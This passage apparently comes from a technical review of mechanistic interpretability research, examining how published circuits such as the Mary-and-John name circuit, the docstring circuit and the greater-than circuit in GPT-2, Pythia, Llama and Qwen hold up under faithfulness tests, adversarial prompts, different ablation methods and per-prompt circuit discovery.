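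The Mary-and-John circuit also exists in GPT-2 medium, where path patching was then used to find the heads for the colour task. The two circuits had 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) were in both. Some of the shared heads detect that a word is repeated, while others copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the middle, where inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name in the name task, while in the colour task three other heads bring information about the object being asked about to the final position and steer the copying heads towards the right colour.

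GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and a negative head, 19.1, to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only head 19.1 to 78.1%.

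The researchers needed the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the 93.7% does not show that the model could have solved the task alone. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong answers was bound to help. The better evidence for reuse is that changing the inhibition heads made the copying heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names.

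Head 19.1 also shows that a head's importance can depend on the task. It is the most important head for the logit difference on the name task, where it attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. On the colour task, it attends mostly to the first token of the prompt and contributes very little.

The amount of overlap depends on the tasks and the model. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 medium has 18 components. Only three of them are also in the circuit for names, and four are in the circuit for colours. In GPT-2 large, five of the ten most important heads for names were also among the top ten for colours, but in GPT-2 XL none were. Several of the top heads for names in GPT-2 XL still copied words on the colour task, though they were not among the most important heads for it. The model may therefore reuse a type of head without depending on the same individual heads.

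### Copying develops before suppression

McDougall and colleagues left open why training produces suppressing heads. These heads may keep the model from being too confident. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Another possibility is that earlier heads first learn to copy words indiscriminately, and suppressing heads then develop to correct them.

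Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested three Pythia models on the name task throughout training. Early on, all three went through a period when they gave the repeated name, the wrong answer, a higher probability than the correct one. At training step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, although its predictions on ordinary text were improving throughout this period. Nine more training runs of the same size, with different random seeds, starting weights or data order, showed the same dip.

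At the lowest point, a group of heads was already copying the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference. The head that would later do most to suppress that name, 8.9, was almost inactive:

| Head 8.9 in the 160-million-parameter model | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the final position to the second "John" | 0.009 | 0.849 | 0.934 |
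| Direct contribution to the logit of "John" | −0.03 | −1.34 | −6.22 |

Step 2,000 is about 4 billion tokens into training. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that copy suppression heads in Pythia emerge at roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens.

Dahiya and Blondin then put the fully trained weights of the suppressing head into the early model and left everything else unchanged. This closed 35% of the gap in logit difference between the early and final models at 160 million parameters, 68% at 410 million and 41% at 1 billion. In the smallest model, accuracy rose to 68.7%. Training this one head therefore accounts for much of the recovery, but other components contribute.

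The order of events fits the idea that suppression develops to correct indiscriminate copying, but Dahiya and Blondin point out that the order might instead come from the training data. To find out which, researchers would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes with it.

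## Testing published circuits on harder prompts

The published circuit for the sentences about Mary and John avoids whichever name is repeated, so it should fail if both names occur twice. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used this weakness to design sentences that GPT-2 small should find hard. They inserted a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives her something. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about the giver instead:

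| Inserted sentence | Mentions of recipient and giver | Logit difference | How often the wrong name wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| About the giver | 1 and 3 | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| About the recipient | 2 and 2 | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence hurts the model's performance only when it repeats the recipient's name, as expected from the circuit. But a model that relied entirely on the circuit's procedure would have to guess between the two names and be wrong half the time, so GPT-2 small must have some other way to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also tested the sentences only on the full model, not on the circuit.

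### A circuit that does better than the model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit as well. They added one or two statements about the recipient to the original templates, such as "Mary was happy", and generated 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's:

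| Mentions of the recipient | Model | Published circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original sentences) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did almost as well on these sentences as before, although it should have failed, while the model did much worse. When the recipient was mentioned three times, the circuit's logit difference was more than two and a half times the model's. A researcher who looked only at the circuit's answers would think it had succeeded on especially hard prompts.

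The model's average logit difference of 2.12 is well above the 1.23 that Wang and colleagues measured with two mentions, perhaps because the inserted wording differs. Nainani and colleagues also report that the model prefers the right name about 89% of the time in this case. They seem to have converted the average logit difference into a probability rather than counted right answers, so we can't compare the 89% directly with the 23.4% error rate.

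### How the test gives away the answer

The circuit does so well because of the way researchers test it. Wang and colleagues defined it by position as well as by head, and the test replaces everything else with averages. On a sentence that mentions both Mary and John twice, this has the following effect:

1. The duplicate-token and induction heads keep their real outputs only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", averages replace them.
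2. The information that "John" is a repeat therefore gets through, but the information that "Mary" is a repeat does not.
3. The S-Inhibition heads, which steer attention away from repeated names, receive a signal about "John" alone.
4. The Name Movers avoid "John" and copy "Mary".

To run this test, a researcher has to mark which token is the giver's second mention. In the original sentences, that token is the only repeated name, so marking it adds little information beyond what the circuit's heads could detect without it. When both names are repeated, a researcher who marks "John" but not "Mary" is in effect choosing which name the circuit avoids. If the circuit kept these heads at the second "Mary" instead, it would probably output "John".

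Nainani and colleagues call this effect S2 Hacking, where S2 stands for the subject's second mention. They traced it by comparing how much attention each head gives to tokens that support the right answer and to tokens that support a wrong one. Duplicate-token head 3.0 attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but clearly more to the giver's name in the circuit. The same preference then appears in induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, which pass it on to S-Inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, head 8.6 splits its attention almost evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary", while in the circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much.

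The other three S-Inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10, favour "John" even in the full model. This helps explain why GPT-2 small still usually answers correctly, but it doesn't explain how these heads identify the giver when both names are repeated.

### The same heads with more connections

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that behave more like the model on the new sentences. They started from the published circuit and restored routes that the test had cut off. The important ones run from the recipient's later mentions to the duplicate-token heads and previous-token heads. Each additional mention required ten more edges:

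| | One mention | Two mentions | Three mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Edges in the circuit | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Share of edges also in the published circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.12 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Share of the model's logit difference | 90% | 77% | 79% |

Adding these edges made the circuits do worse on the task and match the model better. The S-Inhibition heads now also receive the signal that "Mary" is a repeat, which pushes them towards suppressing the right answer, as in the full model.

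Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Their best evidence comes from repeating the path patching on the new sentences. The same Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no other head had a large enough direct effect on the output to count as a new Name Mover. The model therefore seems to reuse the same heads.

The overlap figures are weaker evidence because the researchers built the new circuits by only adding edges to the old one, so every original edge was bound to remain. The 92% is 110 divided by 120. The complete overlap in heads also depends on ignoring position. Wang and colleagues counted a head at two positions as two nodes, and by that count the duplicate-token heads at the second "Mary" are new parts of the circuit.

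It is therefore reasonable to say that the 26 heads generalise to these sentences but the published circuit does not. With its original positions and routes, the circuit wrongly predicts that repeating the recipient's name hardly matters.

The new circuits also leave open how the model chooses between two repeated names. With two mentions of each name, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when the recipient came first in the sentence and 1.20 when the giver did. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous-token head 2.2 causes this gap, because it gives about twice as much attention to whichever name comes first (roughly 0.57 against 0.27). But that extra attention seems likely to have the opposite effect. If head 2.2 passes on more about the recipient's name when it comes first, the later heads should detect the repeat more easily and suppress that name more. The model does better in that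 order, so something else must be involved.

### Looking for the worst cases

Circuits can also fail on their original templates. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched three tasks for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's. The tasks were the Mary-and-John task, the greater-than task, and one in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function.

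The third circuit comes from *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023). A docstring is a description at the start of a function that can list the function's arguments in order. If the arguments include `load`, `size` and `files`, and the docstring has already described `load` and `size`, the model should continue with `files`. The model has four layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. The circuit has eight heads, one of which does different jobs in different parts of the prompt. Heimersheim and Janiak said from the start that the circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance.

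Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso set every component outside a circuit to its value on a corrupted prompt, then measured the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. If the model is almost certain of one token, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means about 1 in 7,000.

They paired the prompts in two ways. Matched pairs follow the original studies, so in the Mary-and-John task the two prompts have the same place and object, while in the greater-than task they have the same event and century. Free pairs combine any clean prompt with any corrupted prompt from the same task. Each test used a million pairs:

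| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: worst | Free: mean | Free: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

With matched pairs, the largest divergence for the Mary-and-John circuit was 15 standard deviations above the mean. About one pair in a hundred had a large divergence, above 2.49.

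A sample cannot show that no worse case exists, but it can put a limit on how common bad cases are. To find an upper limit for the $p$-th percentile, written as a fraction, one can sort $n$ independent results and take the one at rank $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin. The probability that this result is at least as large as the true percentile is

$$\Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(n,p)\le \lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil-1\big].$$

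Estimating the 99th percentile with a margin of half a percentage point and 95% confidence takes 1,049 samples. That is few enough for researchers to check for fairly rare failures as well as averages.

### Kisses, necklaces and basketballs

In one of the worst matched pairs, Stephen and Jacob had fun at a house, and the sentence ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model predicted "Stephen", but the circuit predicted "Jacob" with high confidence. In all ten of the worst pairs listed for this test, the model predicted the right name and the circuit repeated the giver's name.

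Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the sentences on which the circuit did worst involve a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active around romantic objects. Grouping the results by object supported this pattern. "Kiss" and "necklace" had especially high divergences in the most extreme cases, though the circuit also did badly with some other objects.

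The romantic explanation is doubtful. In the ten worst free pairs, "basketball" occurs as often as "kiss", and it is the object in the worst one. All four pairs with "kiss" share the same clean sentence. The dataset has only eight objects, so it is hard to tell what the difficult ones have in common. In the matched test, the ten worst sentences all come from one template, in which the two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere. In three of those pairs, the corrupted prompt included the giver's name, so the replacement values may have promoted the wrong answer. There is still good evidence that the circuit's accuracy depends on the rest of the sentence.

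The docstring circuit's failures in the free test depended heavily on the corrupted prompt. Seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, a function with an argument called `file`. On those pairs, the circuit tended to predict `file`, which did not occur in the clean prompt. Components outside the circuit must therefore be able to supply argument names. With matched pairs, the circuit more often predicted an argument that the docstring had already described.

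The greater-than circuit did much better. With matched pairs, its worst divergence was 0.60, for events that began in 1520. The model's top predictions were the round numbers 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. All six are greater than 20, so here the circuit gets the comparison right but doesn't reproduce the model's bias toward round numbers.

### What free pairing tests

Free pairing raised the mean divergence of the Mary-and-John circuit almost ninefold. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso think the stricter test is fair because places and objects are not part of the published explanation. If the model chooses between the names without using the places and objects, replacing those should make no difference.

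However, KL divergence compares predictions over the whole vocabulary, and a sentence's object may affect how likely the model is to continue with "the" or "her". With free pairs, the replacement values also bring more information from the corrupted sentence into the run. In several of the worst cases, the circuit's most likely next word was "them", which fits a corrupted sentence where one man gives something to two others. Free pairing therefore tests whether the circuit can account for the whole prediction, but Wang and colleagues had only tried to explain the choice between two names.

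The largest free-pair figures are also hard to reconcile with the predictions listed beside them. In two of the ten worst Mary-and-John pairs, with divergences above 13, the circuit's most likely token is the model's answer. The most likely of about 50,000 tokens must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000. If the divergence is calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, this limits it to roughly 11, so either the divergences or the listed predictions must contain an error. The matched results don't have this problem and are enough to show that the averages for two of the three circuits hide serious failures.

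### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

A circuit can also differ from the model by being right when the model is wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on the original kinds of prompts. On 100,000 sentences from the Mary-and-John templates, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 884 times. The researchers measured separately how often the circuit chose the same answer as the model when the model was right and when it was wrong:

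| Circuit and replacement values | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, averages | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Mary and John, values from another prompt | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Docstring, averages | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, values from another prompt | 47.2% | 38.9% |

With averages, the Mary-and-John circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, but it gave the right answer on most of the prompts the model got wrong. Circuits from automated searches also failed to reproduce most of the model's errors on this task. The best of them, with 6,498 edges, reproduced 41.7%.

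Errors may be hard to reproduce just because they tend to be close calls, where a small change to the logits reverses the answer. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with right answers that were equally close. This narrowed the gap between how often circuits matched right and wrong answers in some of the other tasks, but every circuit for the Mary-and-John task still matched the right answers more often.

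They then searched for omitted heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors. On 26,000 new sentences, which included 225 errors, adding 63 head-and-position combinations to the published circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%, and raising the score of the giver's name brought it to 20.4%. The 63 additions therefore restore specific information the model uses, rather than just making the circuit less accurate.

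Part of this information comes from the object. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced and, without changing the sentences, replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with what they would have read if the object had been a snack. This restored the right name in 107 cases. When the researchers also held the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object can affect which name these heads suppress, although it has no role in the published explanation. This might also help explain the circuit's failures on kisses and necklaces, but the model was right in those cases, so the same heads need not be responsible.

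A second source of errors is at the recipient's name, where five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the name and make the Name Movers less likely to retrieve it. Restoring this effect alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. These detailed results concern one circuit, and the researchers do not claim that other circuits miss errors for the same reasons.

### How the ablation method changes the score

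The faithfulness of a circuit can change considerably even if the prompts stay the same. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the Mary-and-John circuit with different versions of the standard experiment. The original test, which ablated whole heads at particular positions and used averages, had given a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues found that:

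- Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. With edges at specific positions, which best matches the published description of the circuit, the median was well above 100%.
- Replacing averages with values from a single other prompt generally lowered the score.
- Ignoring positions, so that a head counted as inside the circuit everywhere or nowhere, also lowered it.
- The score was higher when the giver's name came first, and it rose with the number of sentences in the average.

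The faithfulness score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. The second method gives much more weight to prompts on which the model is nearly undecided, and a few prompts in the retest scored tens of thousands of percent. Faithfulness also varied widely among more typical prompts, so the 87% describes the circuit's average behaviour but not its behaviour on most individual sentences.

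Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in a Pythia model that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. Accuracy fell to zero when they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, because those activations supplied a wrong answer.

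The choice of replacement values also explains why ACDC had recovered the known circuits of two tiny transformers with zero ablation but not with values from other prompts. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same in every prompt, so the edge is necessary only under zero ablation. The official circuit had included this edge. When Miller and colleagues instead used the correct circuits for replacement from other prompts, ACDC and two other search methods recovered both perfectly.

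They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts depends on the ablation and the measure used. Some choices are still better than others, and they recommend that researchers who describe a circuit by its edges and positions also test it at the level of edges and positions.

### Formal tests

A faithfulness of 87% is hard to judge without a standard for comparison. Shi and colleagues proposed three strict statistical tests that an ideal circuit would pass:

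- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to do better than the model as to do worse. Their tolerance allows the circuit to do better on 40–60% of prompts.
- Independence: after the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores have no relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: every edge matters more than edges on random paths added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to circuits in six models or tasks, including the two tiny transformers with known circuits. The induction circuit in this table continues repeated sequences in a two-layer transformer:

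| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known circuits in two tiny transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit's one pass is uncertain, because Shi and colleagues write in an appendix that only the induction circuit and the two known circuits were minimal. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a difference, and they did not measure how often it would miss one.

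In the equivalence test, the Mary-and-John circuit did better than the model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. The greater-than circuit therefore failed every strict test, although it was the most reliable of the three circuits in the worst-case study. These results are compatible because a circuit that is slightly worse than the model on nearly every prompt fails the equivalence test, even if its predictions are never far from the model's.

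A circuit can fail the strict tests and still be more faithful than a random one. The docstring and induction circuits did better than random circuits with 30% of their models' edges, and the Mary-and-John circuit did better than random circuits with 90%. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the Mary-and-John circuit's edges without making it less faithful. As they removed more, its faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, probably because some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

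## Different circuits for variants of one task

When a circuit fails on new prompts, it may be incomplete, or the model may handle those prompts by a different mechanism. The usual workflow can't reveal a different mechanism, because it averages over all the prompts in a task and returns a single circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this workflow on sets of prompts that call for different mechanisms.

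### One circuit from two tasks

They first mixed two tasks that have little in common. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the prompt says what is in each of several boxes and asks about one of them. For example, a prompt might put medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the". The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over blends of the clean and corrupted prompts, they found one circuit from 600 addition prompts, one from 600 entity-binding prompts, and one from 300 of each. Every circuit had 5% of the model's edges. They then measured faithfulness separately on new prompts from each task:

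| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task doesn't work on the other task. The addition circuit does worse on entity binding than a model with every edge ablated, so its score is negative. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task alone. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's two scores might conclude that Llama uses one mechanism for both tasks.

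Averaging edge scores over prompts from two tasks can combine two separate mechanisms into one circuit. Suppose an edge scores 1.0 on addition prompts and 0 on entity-binding prompts. Its average over an equal mixture is 0.5, well above that of an edge that scores 0.1 on both. The search therefore keeps the strongest edges from each task, and the faithfulness test leaves all of them in place on every prompt. On an addition prompt, the addition edges produce the answer and the entity-binding edges interfere little. The combined circuit can pass as easily as a single mechanism because faithfulness measures whether the remaining edges are enough to produce the model's answers.

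The edges in the mixed circuit support this explanation. Of these, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. Because all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains 43% of the addition circuit's edges. It still matches that circuit's score of 0.92, so more than half of the addition circuit's edges were unnecessary for that score. Dropping them made room for edges from the entity-binding circuit.

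The result was similar for all ten combinations of task pair and model that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. In GPT-2 small, for example, they mixed the Mary-and-John task with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of words. The circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on the Mary-and-John task, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Ablating each edge directly, instead of estimating its effect from gradients, gave the same pattern for this pair.

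The effect was less consistent with plain EAP, appearing in seven of nine cases. For addition and entity binding in Llama, EAP's mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for addition alone. Rai and colleagues therefore say that mixing can happen without lowering faithfulness, not that it always does.

### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

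Nobody would deliberately study addition and entity binding as a single task. The practical concern is that a single task may contain a similar mixture. To look for this, Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks and found a separate circuit for each variant. Some variants changed the wording, others the number of items, and others the kind of name or label:

| Task | Number of variants | Examples of changes |
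|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 7 | Order of the names, a third person, "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names |
| Entity binding | 17 | Two to eight boxes, position of the box in question, colours instead of letters |
| Addition | 5 | Three numbers instead of two, questions in words |
| Sequence completion | 3 | Length of the pattern the model has to match |

The study compared two variants only if they differed in one respect and the model did reasonably well on the task. This left 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each pair, the study tested each variant's circuit on both variants.

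The shortfall of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

where $f$ is faithfulness, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the two circuits and $D_j$ is the set of test prompts for variant $j$. The comparison is therefore with the circuit made for those prompts, not with a perfect score.

A small shortfall could be due to chance in which prompts were tested. To estimate this variation, Rai and colleagues drew two random samples of 200 prompts, allowing repeats, from a variant's 200 test prompts and calculated the difference between the same circuit's scores on the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer only if its shortfall was larger than the noise floors of both variants. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with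 a median of 5.6.

For example, the circuit for "Person X" and "Person Y" in GPT-2 small scored 0.83 on its own prompts. The circuit for ordinary names scored 0.56 there, a shortfall of 27 points compared with a floor of 4. In the other direction, the scores were 0.73 and 0.60, again a larger gap than the floor. This pair failed in both directions. The full results were:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
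|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Circuits for sequence completion always transferred, while the Mary-and-John task had the highest share of failures in both directions.

Some large changes in meaning had little effect on a circuit's score. In the passive sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by", the answer is still "Mary", but Mary is now the giver. In Llama, the circuit found on ordinary sentences scored 0.90 on passive ones, compared with 0.88 for the circuit found on passive sentences. This fits the idea that the model picks the name that occurs once, whatever that person's role.

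### The first box and the last

The largest drop that Rai and colleagues highlight is in Qwen, on prompts that list eight boxes. The prompts differ only in the position of the box in question. These are the scores for two of the circuits, with each variant's own circuit for comparison:

| Position of the box in question | Circuit from first-position prompts | Circuit from eighth-position prompts | Variant's own circuit |
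|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

On questions about the eighth box, the circuit made for those questions scores 0.93 and the first-position circuit scores 0.27. The first-position circuit gets slightly worse along the list, but most of its decline comes between the seventh box and the eighth. The last item therefore seems to be special. It is closest to the question, so the model may be able to retrieve it in a way that doesn't work for earlier items. Rai and colleagues cite research that found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding, where an earlier study had described a single circuit.

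The eighth-position circuit does transfer to the first position by the study's definition, so this pair counts as a one-way transfer. The eighth-position mechanism might include the first-position one, or the two might only overlap.

### How much the failures prove

A one-way failure can also occur because a circuit is poor everywhere. In Qwen, the circuit for three boxes had a faithfulness of only 0.41 on its own prompts and between 0.40 and 0.47 on lists of four to eight boxes. On eight boxes, it scored 62 points lower than the circuit made for eight boxes. But it did no worse there than on its own prompts, so this failure is not evidence that the model handles longer lists differently.

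The definition also treats a higher score as better, even above 1, where the circuit outperforms the full model. The circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on two boxes and counts as transferring. One of the seven pairs that failed in both directions did so only because of this rule. On questions about the third box, Qwen's eighth-position circuit scored 0.96 and failed because the third-position circuit scored 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1.

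The noise floors cover only part of the uncertainty, because they keep each circuit fixed and vary the test prompts. Running the search again on new prompts from the same variant would produce a somewhat different circuit. Rai and colleagues measured how different by splitting the prompts from one variant into halves and finding a circuit on each. Their measure of overlap was the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit:

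| Circuits compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two random sets of edges | 0.03 |
| Variants where neither circuit transfers (median) | 0.45 |
| Variants where one circuit transfers (median) | 0.55 |
| Variants where both transfer (median) | 0.54 |
| Two halves of the same variant | 0.58 |

Most circuits from different variants overlap almost as much as two circuits from the same variant. This comparison makes the variants look a little more similar than they are, since each same-variant circuit comes from a search on half the prompts, which is probably less stable. Even so, the edges give little sign of a different mechanism in the 86 pairs that failed in only one direction. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions stand out, and Rai and colleagues reserve their strongest claim for those.

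The best evidence among the seven is the change from names to "Person X" and "Person Y", which failed in both directions in all three models. Even this variant changes more than the vocabulary. Its prompts end with the word "Person", and the answer always comes right after an earlier "Person" in the sentence, so heads that continue repeated phrases may help in a way they can't with ordinary names.

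### Sorting the prompts before the search

If different prompts call for different mechanisms, one remedy is to separate them before looking for a circuit. Rai and colleagues added such a step to the usual workflow and left the search itself unchanged:

1. Run the attribution method on each prompt separately, which gives every edge a score for that prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution, ignoring signs, and record only which edges are in the set.
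3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt.
4. Sort the prompts into groups with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm (k-means).
5. Find one circuit for each group.

The algorithm never receives the names of the tasks or variants. Rai and colleagues used those labels only afterwards, to examine the groups.

When the researchers mixed prompts from several tasks, the method sorted them into groups that each contained prompts from only one task, in all three models. In GPT-2 small, it formed seven groups, four from the Mary-and-John task and three from sequence completion. A circuit from any of these groups was highly faithful on that group's task and scored close to zero on nearly all prompts from the other task. When the researchers divided the same prompts at random, every circuit worked moderately well on both tasks, because each group contained prompts from both.

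Within a task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, all the Mary-and-John prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in groups dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected from random assignment. The new circuits clearly divided the two variants between them in four of the seven pairs, and did so more weakly in a fifth. Random groups produced such a division in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, sorting by attribution was not consistently better than dividing the prompts at random.

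These within-task tests also gave the algorithm the number of variants in the mixture, which a researcher with a new task would not know. When the algorithm had to set the number of groups itself, it typically made ten, even though there were only two or three variants.

Separate groups may not mean separate mechanisms either. In Llama, the method perfectly separated prompts like "10 + 50 =" from prompts like "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", yet each variant's circuit scored at least 0.90 on the other. The attribution scores seem to reflect differences in how the model processes the two kinds of prompt, even when the same edges are enough for both. For this reason, Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses. They do not settle how to describe what a group's prompts have in common or how to assign a new prompt to a group.

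### A circuit for every prompt

One can also find a circuit for each prompt, without averaging across prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* with a method called ACC++, which needs neither a corrupted prompt nor a patched run. It works backwards from the answer, identifying what made each attention head attend where it did.

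Before the softmax, a head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$ depends on a score that, leaving aside details of particular models, has the form

$$x_i^{\top}\,\Omega\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

$x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual streams at the two positions, and $\Omega$ is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$. The score is high if the stream at position $i$ is large along some $u_k$ and the stream at position $j$ is large along the matching $v_k$. Each pair therefore gives earlier components a way to influence the head.

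ACC++ splits every earlier component's output into parts along these directions and ranks the parts by their effect on the attention weight. It then removes them in order, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. For the Mary-and-John task, the threshold was 2.5 times the average weight at that position. Franco and colleagues call the removed parts signals. The method then repeats the procedure on the heads that produced those signals. Every step uses only arithmetic on values from one ordinary run.

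ACC++ does not compare the prompt with a second one, so it can detect components that a comparison would miss because their output is the same for both prompts in a matched pair. However, removing a signal in effect sets it to zero, so the method still makes a choice about what counts as the absence of information. The trace also stops at MLP layers, so if an MLP layer wrote an important signal, the trace includes the layer but does not show what caused it to write the signal.

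### Names in one model, wording in another

Franco and colleagues built 3,000 sentences for the Mary-and-John task, with 100 for each combination of 15 templates and two orders of the names. They traced a circuit for every sentence that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. The three models gave three different results:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for sentences that name the recipient first and one for sentences that name the giver first. The templates made no clear difference.
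- In Pythia-160M, there were many smaller groups, which followed the wording of the templates. The order of the names had little consistent effect.
- In Gemma-2 2B, neither the order nor the template divided the circuits cleanly.

In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues' sorting method put most sentences with the recipient first in one group and most with the giver first in another. In Qwen, it left both orders in the same group. A list of variants that divides one model's prompts well may therefore be wrong for another model.

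The divisions also became clearer as Franco and colleagues described the circuits in more detail. They were least clear when a circuit was described only by its heads and MLP layers, clearer when it was described by its edges, and clearest when each edge also included the direction that carried the signal. So part of the difference between the two orders is in the signals passed between components, rather than in which components take part.

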